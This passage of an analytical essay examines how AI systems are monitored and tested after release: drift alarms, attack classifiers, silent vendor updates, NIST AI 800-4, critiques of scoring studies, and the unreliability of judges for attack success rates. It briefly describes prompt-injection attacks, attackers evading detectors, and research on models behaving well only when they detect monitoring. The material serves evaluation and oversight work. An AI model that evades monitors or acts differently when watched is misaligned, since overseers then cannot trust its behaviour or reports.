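Suppose the invented office assistant carries out 10 of 500 hidden instructions in one quarter and 20 in the next. If the runs are independent, a difference that large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time, so a drift alarm based on a conventional significance test wouldn't flag the doubling. The assistant would still fail in the second quarter, because the invented clause allows only 10.

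Attack classifiers check a request or document before it reaches the main model, or an answer or action before it takes effect. The company sets a threshold score, and the classifier blocks items that score above it or sends them to a person. Drift statistics are a poor substitute for these classifiers because one hostile document among 10,000 barely changes any average.

Real attacks are rare, so even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 100 contain an attack. A classifier that catches 90 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of ordinary requests would raise 90 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Staff who check every alarm would find an attack in roughly one out of 12. The company can raise the threshold for an alarm to reduce this work, but the classifier will then miss more attacks.

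The company also can't count the attacks the classifier missed. Fewer alarms may mean that attackers have given up or have learned to avoid detection, as adaptive attackers did against detectors tested before release. Planting known test attacks in live traffic gives the company some labels, but only for attacks it already knows how to make.

The model itself may also produce misleading evidence. Rao and colleagues cite research on the risk that a model will behave well when it can tell it is being monitored. They also cite promising early results from monitoring a model's written reasoning, with the caveat that developers may have to accept a slightly weaker model or higher running costs to keep that monitoring possible.

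### Silent updates by vendors

Many companies build products on a language model that another company runs. The vendor can change the model, its hidden instructions or its filters without changing the name that customers' software uses to reach it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites a case from 2023, when the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 percent between March and June. This happened partly because the later version wrapped its code in formatting marks that the test didn't remove. Software that ran the output unedited would have broken even if the model hadn't become worse at programming. The paper proposes that companies treat a hosted model like any other software component and test each change before adopting it.

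Customers first have to discover that something has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found a cheap way to do so. A language model produces text in small units called tokens, and some services return the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each leading candidate. The researchers send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and repeat this to get an average for each candidate. They then compute

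S = (1/T) · Σ |ā_before − ā_after|,

where T is the number of candidate tokens and ā is a token's average log probability. To decide whether S is too large to be chance, they repeatedly shuffle the "before" and "after" responses and count how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much.

In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Checking one service hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two alternatives. The team checked 189 endpoints (the addresses through which software reaches a model) hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Nearly all were at companies that host other developers' models, so the rate may not apply to the large laboratories' own services.

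The method detects that a service has changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. Either new hardware or a backdoor can trigger an alarm. The method also needs log probabilities, and only 23 percent of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids this requirement by using prompts for which different outputs are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model visibly changes its answers. This second method needs only the output text, and its developers demonstrated it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers.

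Vendors could disclose their changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine model developers. Eight kept a public log of changes, but these logs covered launches and prices much better than changes in behaviour. Only two developers flagged changes relevant to safety. The name "deepseek-chat" pointed to ten successive releases over 19 months.

None of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests is the one in the published safety evaluation. Anthropic came closest by naming the fixed version it tested. A customer who reads that attacks on a model succeeded 2 percent of the time therefore has to trust that the vendor still serves the same model with the same safeguards. In the study, one person did the scoring using only public information, and a co-author checked the evidence. Verification seems feasible,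 because the hosting company Replicate already labels each deployed version with a code computed from its contents. A customer can use that code to confirm later that the version is identical to the one they tested.

Six of the nine developers also have terms that prohibit benchmarking or could be read as prohibiting it. A customer that follows such terms strictly may be unable to run some of the tests that would reveal a silent update.

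### What practitioners told NIST

NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, is the broadest recent account of these difficulties. NIST's *New Report* gives its release date as 9 March 2026. The team held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 members of NIST's AI Consortium. The acknowledgements mention about 200 outside experts, and an appendix gives total attendance as over 250, but the three workshop figures add up to 216.

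The team also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted statements from the workshops into six categories of monitoring, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way:

| Category | What it checks | Difficulties reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Baselines, drift, missing labels |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | Logs scattered across many machines |
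| Human factors | Whether people get clear, high-quality results | Unknown users and intentions; burdensome feedback forms |
| Security | Where attack or misuse is possible | Deceptive behaviour by the system |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Changing rules; little tracking of breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | No agreed measures of benefit; models that anyone can download and run |

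Practitioners complained most directly about the lack of trusted guidelines. One participant said there were no standards to monitor against, and others didn't know of any vetted commercial tools. Participants also said it was often unclear what to measure. Some added that each use of AI needs its own metrics, which makes it hard to build one monitoring tool for a whole organisation.

Participants had no agreed answer on cadence either. They asked whether "continuous" monitoring really means continuous, and whether to re-evaluate systems on a schedule or after particular events. Customers may miss even an obvious trigger, such as a vendor's update, as the silent changes show.

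The workshops covered how people use these systems relatively more than the papers did, and security relatively less. Researchers may therefore be neglecting problems that practitioners meet every day. However, the participants were not a representative sample, and the counts measure how often a subject came up, not how serious it is.

NIST AI 800-4 catalogues these problems but doesn't prescribe solutions. When NIST released it, it invited comments on how best to support post-deployment monitoring.

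### How many organisations monitor

Some of the best figures on monitoring come from hospitals, because an annual American survey asks them about predictive AI, such as software that warns of sepsis. According to a brief from the US health department's technology policy office, ASTP (2025), 71 percent of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Healthcare Dive reports from the same brief that 79 percent of those hospitals evaluated or monitored it after installation, 82 percent checked it for accuracy, and 74 percent for bias.

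Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, analysed the same survey and put post-installation monitoring in 2024 at only 58.1 percent. They most likely used a stricter definition. Hospitals were asked what proportion of their models they had evaluated, and the lower figure appears to count only those that monitor most or all of them. If so, about a fifth of the hospitals using predictive AI monitor some models but leave many unmonitored.

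The 58 percent figure may be too high, because the question combines evaluation with monitoring, so a hospital that checked its models once after installation could answer yes. Participation is voluntary, and hospitals that didn't respond tended to be smaller and more rural, though Huang and colleagues adjusted their figures for this. Hospitals will struggle to find out about updates if they don't know who developed their models, and Huang and colleagues found that the share unsure of the developer rose from 1 percent in 2023 to 16.8 percent in 2024.

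Plans made before release appear to be much rarer. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding by Dolin and colleagues that only about 9 percent of FDA-approved healthcare AI came with a post-deployment surveillance plan. This is consistent with the hospital figures, because a hospital can monitor a product even if its maker never planned to.

### Customary alarm levels and the standards

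The PSI levels of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.25 and the 5 percent significance level are conventions. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that rules of thumb are hard to justify statistically, while significance tests are misleading in large samples. None of the general standards and frameworks appears to use any of these levels for drift, although the requirements of the EU's draft cybersecurity standard are not public. NIST's Playbook comes closest by suggesting statistical tests and control limits, but it gives no values.

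A provider could still write "PSI above 0.2" into its monitoring plan under EN 18286, the EU's quality management standard. An auditor would then have a threshold to check, but the provider could change the PSI by choosing different bins. In the lender's larger shift, from 50, 30 and 20 percent to 30, 30 and 40, three bins give a PSI of 0.241. If the provider merges the middle and low bands, the PSI for the same applicants falls to 0.169, which is too low to trigger the alarm. A standard that fixed the alarm level would also have to fix the bins, the reference sample and the minimum number of records.

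A standard could set a test for the monitor. Singh's experiment provides a simple model. It measured false alarms on unchanged census data, then detection after a deliberate shift in the recorded ages. A provider could run both checks on its own data and report the results. Both are needed because a bad monitor could easily pass either one alone. In Singh's experiment, a detector called maximum mean discrepancy raised almost no false alarms at its default settings but missed nearly every shift.

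## Studies that score the standards for gaps

Several research teams have scored AI standards and frameworks on how much they leave out. They did find vague passages, but their scores are much weaker evidence of gaps. None of the teams tested whether frameworks with better scores lead to safer systems.

### The 2025 audit of three frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to score the standards for gaps. It audits NIST's AI Risk Management Framework; ALTAI, an EU self-assessment checklist; and the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO).

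Five researchers who were not authors of the paper read each text line by line. They looked for "security concerns", meaning recommendations that could weaken security if an organisation followed them as written. The final list has 136 concerns: 78 in the NIST text, 28 in ALTAI and 30 in the ICO toolkit.

Many of these concerns are about requirements that lack details needed to apply them, such as timing, a test method or a pass mark. The researchers noted that NIST calls for "regular tracking" without giving a frequency or method, and refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them. Other concerns, such as the one about the ICO toolkit's request that information be "easy to understand", have little to do with attacks.

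The team rated each concern's probability from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4, then multiplied the two to get a risk score. The average score, which the paper calls the Risk Severity Index, ranged from 9.21 for ALTAI to 10.54 for NIST, out of a possible 20. The best-known results come from another index, the Compliance-Security Gap Percentage:

CSGP = (concerns rated high or extremely high ÷ all concerns) × 100.

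The published values are 69.23 percent for NIST, 75 percent for ALTAI and 80 percent for the ICO toolkit. In their July 2025 revision, Madhavan and colleagues summarise the first figure by writing that NIST "fails to address 69.23 percent of identified risks".

### Working the index by hand

The formula doesn't support that summary. It divides the number of serious flaws the researchers found in the text by the total number of flaws they found. They didn't list the risks and check how many of them NIST addresses. A framework that handled 99 risks perfectly and had only one flaw would score 100 percent if that flaw was serious.

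The index can also get worse when a framework improves. By the published figure, 54 of NIST's 78 concerns are serious. If NIST fixed the other 24 and changed nothing else, its score would worsen from 69.23 to 100 percent.

The published values don't match the paper's own counts either:

| Framework | All concerns | Rated high or extremely high | CSGP by hand | Published CSGP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
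| NIST | 78 | 19 + 30 = 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 0 + 17 = 17 | 60.7% | 75.00% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 3 + 16 = 19 | 63.3% | 80.00% |

The counts here come from the chapters on each framework in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, because the paper's summary table swaps the NIST and ALTAI rows. The mismatch probably arises because the paper defines "high" in two ways. A concern with likely probability and moderate severity is high under the formula but medium under the risk matrix in the appendix. Four or five such concerns per framework would explain the whole mismatch.

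The choice of definition strongly affects the comparison. In the published figures, the ICO toolkit is almost 11 percentage points worse than NIST. Calculating the scores by hand puts the two half a point apart and moves ALTAI from second worst to best. The paper's discussion section gives yet another value for NIST, 56.41 percent.

A third index, the Attack Vector Potential Index, is supposed to measure exposure to attack. The team sorted the concerns by cause, such as "under-defined process" or "ambiguous specification", and computed

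AVPI = Σ (nᵢ / n) · (rᵢ / r),

where nᵢ is the number of concerns with cause i, rᵢ is the sum of their risk scores, and n and r are the totals. If concerns have about the same average risk score whatever their cause, this is just the sum of the squared shares. ALTAI's 28 concerns split into 19, 5 and 4, which gives

(19/28)² + (5/28)² + (4/28)² ≈ 0.51.

That matches the published value exactly, and the same shortcut reproduces the published 0.29 for NIST and 0.30 for the ICO toolkit. The index therefore measures how concentrated the causes are and contains almost no information about attacks. A framework with a single trivial concern would get the worst possible score, 1, while one with 400 grave concerns spread evenly over four causes would get 0.25.

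The fourth index gives each cause its share of the total risk score. The shares add up to 1, so their average is always 1 divided by the number of causes. ALTAI's average of 0.33 is higher than the 0.25 of the other two only because it has three causes instead of four. The outside experts removed the fourth when they rejected ALTAI's only "unenforceable" control as harmless, so its score got worse because it had one fewer flaw.

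### How far the raters agreed

The five researchers agreed closely on which passages were concerns. Their Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.84 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Madhavan and colleagues report no alpha for the probability and severity ratings, which the first two indices depend on. The researchers settled their differences on those ratings by discussion.

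Four industry experts then checked a subset of the concerns, mostly the more serious ones, in surveys that took about 65 minutes on average. A concern needed support from three of the four experts, and the team dropped 12 concerns after this check. The audit had no equivalent check for concerns the researchers had missed.

The survey assessed whether an organisation would be vulnerable if it followed the text strictly "without additional measures". This makes it hard to distinguish a framework that omits a pass mark from one that calls for the company to set its own. NIST's framework calls for the company to set its own, so a company that followed it properly would have to add a pass mark. Leaving that choice to the company may still be a bad idea, but it is a different flaw from failing to address pass marks at all.

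Counting concerns also penalises long texts. According to the paper, NIST's high total is partly due to its broader coverage. A one-sentence standard requiring systems to be "appropriately robust" might contain only one concern.

### Marked down for what they never set out to cover

Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge that ALTAI and the ICO toolkit were written to promote trustworthy AI and protect people's rights, not as security standards. They argue that organisations use these texts as security guides anyway. If so, the audit is a fair warning to those organisations, but weak evidence that the texts fail at their intended purposes.

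A company can also use several standards together. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, argues that general standards such as ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, can reduce some AI risks if companies get guidance on applying them to AI. An audit that scores each framework separately will count a gap even where a company's other standards already fill it.

Scope is a more serious problem in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026), which rates five frameworks against ten causes of security failure in public bodies that adopt AI. Two of the frameworks, NIST's AI framework and ISO/IEC 42001, concern AI specifically, and the other three cover cybersecurity or IT in general. Of the 50 ratings, six were "Full", 23 "Partial" and 21 "None".

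Salahuddin and colleagues rated all five frameworks "None" for "shadow AI" (staff using AI tools without approval), though they write that a ministry managing its staff's use of consumer AI is outside the stated scope of ISO/IEC 42001. The rating is useful to a ministry looking for help with that problem, but it doesn't show a defect in the standard. The ten causes don't include missing adversarial tests or missing drift monitoring, so the study has little direct bearing on either.

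The ratings are the three authors' own judgements, and some are doubtful. They rate NIST's AI framework "Full" on explaining AI decisions because of its "Explain function", but the framework's four functions are Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. They also say that none of the five frameworks addresses the "governance vacuum", in which no unit is responsible for staff use of AI, but in their table they rate all five "Partial" on it.

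### When a mention counts as coverage

In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) compared 18 frameworks with a list of AI risks that their auditing company, Eticas, uses. A framework gets the top mark for a category if at least one risk in that category closely matches something in the framework's text. Eleven of the 18 get the top mark for security and misuse, including the AI Act, through Article 15, and ISO/IEC 42001, though neither contains a test or a pass mark for attacks. The marks therefore show which subjects a framework raises but don't measure how well it specifies them.

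Even by this generous measure, only five of the 18 frameworks get the top mark for risks specific to AI agents. The AI Act and NIST's AI framework have weaker matches, and ISO/IEC 42001 has none.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues attribute this to timing. They place the rise of agents in late 2024, after NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act, and say this rise took about 18 months, while laws and standards take years. They write that all the frameworks with direct coverage date from 2025 or later, but their table also gives the top mark to AIR 2024, a research taxonomy published in 2024.

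The dates are good evidence that drafters weren't thinking of today's agents, but the older texts can still apply to agents where their duties are as general as Article 15's. That article's lack of a test also affects other AI systems.

*UGAF-ITS* (2026) scores coverage in the opposite direction. It proposes a single set of controls for AI in transport systems and calculates how much of three existing frameworks those controls satisfy. They satisfy 94.5 percent of ISO/IEC 42001, 91.9 percent of the AI Act and 88.7 percent of NIST's framework. A high percentage means that the new controls meet most of a framework's requirements, not that the framework is thorough. Vague wording in a framework may even raise the percentage, because almost any robustness control satisfies a call for "appropriate" robustness.

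*UGAF-ITS* gives a mandatory duty under the AI Act the same weight in its calculation as a voluntary NIST suggestion. Dhiman warns against erasing such differences when combining the three texts, because they also produce different evidence: a conformity assessment under the Act, a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, and a company's own statement under NIST's framework.

Counting how many of the six parts of an operational requirement a text includes avoids some of these errors. But the count also depends on a reader's judgement, and a text could score six out of six even if the pass mark it sets is far too lenient.

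### Gaps in what companies do

*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examines gaps in companies' practice instead of in the standards. Its taxonomy lists 20 ways a provider can fall short of the AI Act's technical requirements. The six under robustness include having no adversarial tests and no continuous monitoring for drift. Under accuracy, the taxonomy distinguishes measuring performance without setting an acceptance threshold from testing thoroughly before release and then stopping measurement. This distinction is useful because the two gaps need different fixes.

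Driouich and colleagues, from the travel technology company Amadeus, tested software that finds gaps in compliance questionnaires. The 41 questionnaire items they used came from nine AI systems and contained 37 gaps. The paper lists a missing threshold in three of the systems, missing drift monitoring in two and missing adversarial tests in one. Nine systems are far too few to estimate how common such gaps are. Two experts decided which gaps were present, and the team acknowledges that it didn't formally measure agreement between annotators at scale.

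The software identified every case in which a company kept its logs for too short a time, with no false alarms, because it only had to compare the stated period with the Act's six-month minimum. Its lowest score, 0.68 out of 1, was for judging whether the people overseeing a system had adequate information about it. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the argument that a fixed number makes a duty easier to check.

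The taxonomy defines the robustness gap as the absence of adversarial testing and doesn't specify how good a test must be. If the seller of CV-ranking software tested it with only 20 hidden instructions, the seller would probably have no robustness gap.

### Authors with an alternative to offer

Most of these studies find a gap and then offer something to fill it. Salahuddin and colleagues derive the requirements for a planned maturity model from the same ten causes they used to rate the existing frameworks, so their model should score well by design. In *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, Catapang (2026) argues that the AI Act and NIST's framework often lack enforceable controls, then proposes a system of checks at each stage of development but leaves its empirical validation for later. Madhavan and colleagues have less to gain from finding gaps, though they recommend that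 organisations adopt their indices.

Eticas has the clearest commercial interest, which it discloses, but it shows what a more concrete test could look like, using published results on leaks of personal data from an early version of GPT-4. The model revealed email addresses from its context in 0 percent of trials when the prompt contained no example of such a leak, 51 percent with one example and 84 percent with three. Eticas gives its worst severity rating to rates of 60 percent or more, so it gave the model an E, the lowest grade.

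The example specifies an attack, a method, a metric and a threshold. But Eticas describes the threshold as a first attempt, and keeps the thresholds for most other risks private as part of the service it sells. So a company that pays for an audit can get thresholds that the public standards lack, but outsiders can't check whether they are sensible.

Authors' interest in the result is a better reason to distrust their choice of criteria than their individual findings. They control the criteria, which largely determine the score. Readers can check the findings themselves, for example by confirming that NIST's text gives no interval for "regular tracking".

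### Whether a better score means a safer system

The studies agree that widely used frameworks often name a subject without specifying how to test it, how often, or what result is good enough. Similar gaps also appear outside AI. In 2020, Stevens and colleagues found 148 issues in three American digital-security standards, including requirements that were too general and a lack of provisions for ongoing monitoring. Madhavan and colleagues adapted their method from that study.

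There is much less evidence that vague wording causes harm. Madhavan and colleagues illustrate their concerns with real incidents, such as the 2015 data breach at the health insurer Anthem and the offensive messages posted by Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. These examples show that poor security is harmful, but the ICO toolkit and ALTAI date from 2020 and NIST's framework from 2023, so their wording can't have contributed to either incident.

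The gap scores share a weakness that is common in security research. *A Novel Model for Vulnerability Analysis through Enhanced Directed Graphs* (2021) reports that earlier reviews found hardly any security metric with a solid theoretical basis or good evidence for its claimed correlation. None of the gap-scoring studies compares attack success rates or incidents between companies that follow different frameworks. Even if one did, better results under a stricter framework wouldn't prove that the framework caused them, because companies that already take security seriously might be more likely to choose it.

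## Technical reasons why requirements stay general

Drafters might leave a robustness requirement general because the right test depends on the system, attacks change too fast, and nobody can yet measure robustness reliably. Each of these reasons explains some of the gaps in the standards, but none explains why so few texts specify how often a company must test or monitor.

### Dependence on context

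*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that robustness depends on what must stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes the system must withstand ("robustness to what"), so a usable requirement has to specify both.

Some measure of performance must stay stable, and the right measure depends on which errors matter. Tamponi and colleagues compare a filter that selects harmless videos for children with a system that detects shoplifters. The filter needs high precision, meaning nearly all the videos it shows are harmless. The shop may prefer high recall, meaning the system catches nearly all shoplifters, even if it also raises some false alerts.

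Suppose a change in image quality cuts recall from 90 to 70 percent in both a filter that selects harmless videos and a detector that flags shoplifters, and leaves precision unchanged. The filter now hides 30 of every 100 harmless videos instead of 10, which is a nuisance. The detector misses 30 of every 100 shoplifters instead of 10, which defeats its purpose. A single limit on lost recall would be too strict for the filter or too lax for the detector.

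In Tamponi and colleagues' account, three "drivers" determine which changes matter:

- **Use case:** the field, the task and the surroundings. Software that reads hospital scans may have to cope with different scanners and radiation doses.
- **Data:** images suffer from blur and noise, while text suffers from typos and substituted words, so they need different tests.
- **Model:** designs differ in what upsets them. Batch normalisation, a common training technique, can make a model more accurate but also easier to attack.

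They illustrate this with two published studies of software that detects disease in images. Both use the same general type of neural network.

| | Kidney cancer | Tuberculosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images | Stained tissue under a microscope | Chest X-rays |
| Training data | The Cancer Genome Atlas | A hospital in Shenzhen, China |
| Test data | University of Aachen, Germany | Other Shenzhen images, and a US dataset |
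| Change tested | Six kinds of attack, at three strengths each | Shift from Chinese to US patients |
| Metric | AUROC before and after; attack success rate | AUROC before and after |

AUROC is the chance that the software gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A tolerance for the kidney software would have to include an attack strength, for example a drop in AUROC of at most 0.05 when an attacker may change each pixel by a set amount. For the tuberculosis software, it would have to include a population, for example the same drop on patients from a particular US hospital. The acceptable drop could also differ, since a clinic that confirms every suspected case with a laboratory test can accept more false alarms.

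The two teams were answering different research questions, which weakens the comparison. Kidney software is also used in hospitals that supplied none of its training data, and the kidney team trained on images from one source and tested on images from another. A standard could require both kinds of test for both products. The two studies use the same metric, so they support a common method with separate tolerances more than they support having no tolerances.

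Context explains only part of why requirements stay general. If it explained everything, narrow fields would have numerical limits and broad ones wouldn't. FIDO's limits for fake faces and the FDA-reviewed limits for single medical devices fit this pattern, but China's 90 percent mark doesn't, because it applies to chatbots that discuss almost anything. Ranking CVs is also a narrow task, yet none of the standards and frameworks compared earlier limits how often instructions hidden in CVs may succeed. Context also doesn't explain the missing test intervals, because a standard could set a maximum interval for all systems even though those that keep learning may need more frequent tests.

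### Attacks that change faster than standards

The EU's AI standards have been in development for more than three years, while an attack can go out of date in months. In CAISI's tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, new attacks succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the best old one, so a test using only the old attacks would have greatly overstated the model's robustness.

Attack sets become outdated, partly because developers train their models to resist known attacks. Attacks that broke weaker models in Gray Swan's agent competition also rarely worked on stronger ones, so a set collected from this year's models will probably be too easy a test for next year's.

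Benchmarks also become less reliable as they age. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) gives the example of a benchmark built in 2024 from flaws in open-source software. By 2026 the fixes are public, so a newly trained agent may score well because it has memorised them. The benchmark also contains none of the kinds of flaw that have become common since 2024.

This is a good argument against writing particular attacks into a standard. The invented clause for the office assistant, with its annex of 500 documents, has this weakness. But drafters have mostly named types of attack and left the schedule open, which is the reverse of what they would do if ageing were the main reason for generality. Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, lists types of attack, and few texts set an interval for tests after release. Listing types is defensible, because "data poisoning" stays meaningful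 for longer than any one poisoned dataset. Leaving out the interval is harder to defend, because fast-changing attacks are a reason to retest often and a 90-day interval would still apply when new attacks appear.

Regimes that set numerical requirements deal with outdated tests by specifying how to renew them. China's standard requires monthly updates to its question banks, and FIDO's laboratories choose their own fakes to test with. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* proposes that security benchmarks, like a consumer price index, use a representative basket of tasks that is updated as threats change.

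A pass mark could stay the same while the attacks changed, but an assistant might fail a harder set of attacks even if it was no less secure than before. Statisticians handle the same problem in price indices by pricing the old and new baskets of goods in the same period. Testers could likewise run both sets of attacks on the same systems and measure how much harder the new set is.

### Immature measurement

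A pass mark is fair only if different testers would reach roughly the same result. For harmful text they often don't, because the result depends on who or what judges the answers. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 responses from two versions of Meta's Llama model. The newer version's attack success rate was 1.9 percent with one judge and 7.7 percent with another, so under a 5 percent limit it would pass or fail depending on the judge.

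Those two judges also disagreed about which version was easier to attack, while a human reviewer found little difference between the versions. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the responses, but the other 112 included most of the attacks that the reviewer counted as successful. When few attacks succeed, the success rate depends heavily on such borderline cases.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, found an even larger gap. They took the prompts and judges from five safety benchmarks and tried every combination on 13 models. For one set of prompts, the benchmark's own judge rated about 97 percent of responses unsafe, while another benchmark's judge rated about 12 percent of the same responses unsafe. The first judge counts almost anything that resembles an answer as unsafe, while the second looks for specific harmful details.

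A standard could remove that kind of disagreement by defining harm and naming the judge, but the judge's mistakes would be harder to remove. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), leading automated judges do no better than chance, on average, under the conditions that attack tests create. The best judge in Wan and colleagues' study agreed well with the human reviewer, but most of the responses were easy to classify.

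Even with a perfect judge, two attack success rates may measure different things. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported 89 percent for its own method and 31 percent for a rival. The new method had 392 responses to choose from for each harmful request, and the rival had one, so repeated attempts alone could explain much of the gap. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated undisguised harmful requests to an older Llama model up to 50 times each, they succeeded for 83 percent.

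The link between a test score and harm in use is weaker still. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on the share of binary outcomes such as "harmful" or "harmless". Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for the levels. The team suggests at least adjusting for how often users make each kind of request:

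exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests.

In the paper's example, Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 percent of test prompts about self-harm and 84.8 percent of those about sexual content. Self-harm made up 0.05 percent of requests in a collection of real chatbot conversations, and sexual content made up 5.93 percent. The paper's formula multiplies each topic's share of requests by the share of prompts the model didn't refuse. This gives about 1 unrefused request in 90,000 for self-harm and 1 in 110 for sexual content, an 800-fold difference that the refusal rates alone don't show. (The paper's table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula.) The formula measures exposure rather than harm, and one answer about self-harm could do more harm than hundreds of explicit stories.

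For very rare harms, no practical test can support a pass mark. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test meant to distinguish a system with a harm rate p from one with half that rate. If each test is independent and none produces harm, the odds in favour of the safer system double only when the number of tests reaches about

n ≈ 1.39 / p.

About 140 tests are enough at a harm rate of 1 percent, but even 100,000 tests are too few when the rate is below about 1 in 72,000. A model that helped one user in a million build a weapon would almost certainly pass, so a regulator would need other evidence, such as expert attacks that distinguish safe from unsafe models more clearly.

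Immature measurement is therefore a strong explanation for the lack of pass marks, especially for rare or contested harms, but a weaker one for common and concrete harms. The benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared ranked models similarly on fraud (average correlation 0.84) but not on privacy (0.29). The safest and least safe models also tended to keep their ranks across benchmarks, so a pass mark that failed only the least safe models might work before anyone can reliably rank those in between.

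Technical difficulty explains general requirements least well in the case of prompt injection. A program can easily check whether an attack succeeded, such as whether the assistant sent the stolen email, yet the published texts contain no pass mark for resisting these attacks.

A company can also measure regularly without agreed metrics, because it needs only a measure that it applies the same way each time to notice that a system has got worse. In 2025 the White House replaced its annual minimum for reviewing federal agencies' AI with "periodic" review, even though measurement hadn't become any less mature.

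### Requirements without a fixed score

A standard can specify a test in detail and leave out the pass mark. Here is an invented example for the office assistant:

> The provider shall test the assistant before each release, after any change to the model, its tools or its filters, and at least every 90 days. In each test, testers who know the assistant's defences shall try at least 300 times to make it follow a hidden instruction. The provider shall send the authority the number of attempts, the number in which the assistant carried out the instruction, and a list of changes since the last test.

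This clause specifies the attack, the metric, the timing and much of the method. It doesn't depend on a list of attacks that will become outdated, and it suits any assistant that reads outside documents. Its weakness is that a provider whose assistant fails 40 percent of the time still complies. But the authority would know that rate, and after a year of reports from many providers it would have a much better basis for choosing a limit.

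For harmful text, the clause would also have to cover the judge. Wan and colleagues recommend that testers state their definition of harm, check the judge against a small sample labelled by people, and report its instructions, version and cut-off score. The cut-off alone can change the result. With one judge that scored responses from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6 percent when scores of 3 and above counted as successes and 1.3 percent when only 5s did. Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend reporting the judge's error rate separately for each system, because a judge that misreads one product's style can make that product look less safe than an equally safe one.

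Khan and Hadfield-Menell suggest that standards bodies set minimum rules of evidence like these without mandating a particular benchmark. That would make reports easier to check, though two companies could still choose benchmarks of very different difficulty.

### Sector standards and a repository of tests

Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping general standards for shared principles and terms, and adding standards for particular fields. Each field would get a list of the changes its systems are likely to encounter, linked to the use case, data and model, along with their causes and possible remedies. This addresses context dependence directly, and the Commission's standardisation request allows this approach.

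The Commission's Joint Research Centre has favoured a small number of general requirements that are still "sufficiently prescriptive and clear", with sector rules only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues think this combination is hardly feasible. The European committee hasn't yet finished even the general requirements. The plans that Tamponi and colleagues reviewed included specifications for computer vision and language processing, which are kinds of technology rather than uses such as recruitment or credit scoring.

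To keep guidance from going out of date, Tamponi and colleagues propose that the European standards bodies maintain a repository of recommended tests, metrics and thresholds. Companies could suggest methods and report what had worked for them, and the standards bodies would use this to decide what to update. The nearest existing equivalent is the OECD's catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, which Tamponi and colleagues describe as out of date and not designed around context.

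The repository's legal status would be a difficulty because the Commission examines a particular text before it cites a standard, and it could hardly give a presumption of conformity to tests that others might add later. If the repository were only informative, as companies' contributions to it would be, it could improve practice quickly but wouldn't settle what counts as compliance. The standards bodies could partly solve this by putting a stable procedure in the cited standard and publishing dated sets of tests alongside it.

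Someone would also have to maintain the repository for years. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Between Rigor and Reality* that the field has no established norms for when to revise or retire a benchmark. They interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks, some of whom didn't know whether anyone used their work. Those in industry relied on internal tests, user logs and feedback instead of published benchmarks. Five interviews can't show how common this is, but a repository that companies neither use nor report to would go out of date like any other list.

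### Shared benchmarks

The most developed shared test of resistance to attack comes from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes its first complete version. The test gives a model 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 hazards, in both plain and disguised forms. Across eight models that anyone can download, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.1 percent for plain requests to 18.7 percent for disguised ones.

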